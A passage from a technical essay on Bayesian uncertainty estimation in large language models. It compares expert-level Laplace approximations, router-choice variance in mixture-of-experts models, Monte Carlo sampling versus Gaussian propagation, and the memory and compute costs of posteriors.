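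In *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a Laplace approximation to the second linear layer of each expert. This improved ECE and NLL on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE without changing how the models were trained. The method covers only uncertainty about what each expert computes, whereas Li and Wicker's covers only uncertainty about which experts should run.

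A one-pass method could represent a switch by running every expert that has a reasonable chance of selection. If expert $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being chosen, and its output has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then for $K=1$ with full weight on the chosen expert,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_i \pi_i\big[\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2\big], \qquad \bar\mu = \sum_i \pi_i\mu_i$$

This gives the correct 0.85 in the example. But running the extra experts gives up some of the computational savings that make the design attractive. The next layer also still receives a single mean and variance for an output that is always either +1 or −1. Keeping the alternatives separate would soon become impossible, because two plausible choices in each of 40 layers make about a trillion paths.

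Monte Carlo sampling avoids this problem because the router selects experts separately for each sample. It still needs variances for every expert, including those that rarely run. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, and a diagonal posterior would add 60 GB of variances. *Bayesian-LoRA* avoided this addition by sampling only an adapter on that model. On the MATH problems, it improved NLL and ECE without reducing accuracy.

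### What more hardware would change

More chips would remove the obstacles that grow in proportion to the size of the model or the number of samples, such as extra passes, diagonal variances, larger caches and GAPA's stored vectors. But the money might be better spent on something else, such as a larger model. Ten samples from an 8-billion-parameter model need roughly as much computation as one pass through an 80-billion-parameter model, so a fair test would compare the two.

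Full covariances between activations are infeasible for long texts but feasible for small experiments. With a 100-token prompt, all the covariances in one layer would take 336 GB in the 8-billion-parameter model and 12 GB in the smallest GPT-2. Researchers could therefore already measure how much accuracy the diagonal approximation loses in a real language model.

Better hardware would not fix errors in the approximations themselves. Even with an exact covariance matrix, a Gaussian cannot describe an attention output whose distribution has two separate peaks, or a layer that switches between two experts. Sampling can describe both, and its random error shrinks as the number of samples grows, so more computing power favours sampling over propagation.

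Neither approach can produce a posterior for a model that lacks one. Adding variances to a released model would require pretraining it again with a method such as IVON, or estimating the curvature from a large sample of its training data, which most developers do not publish. Even then, the posterior would need to be drastically simplified, and its accuracy would depend on which correlations were kept.
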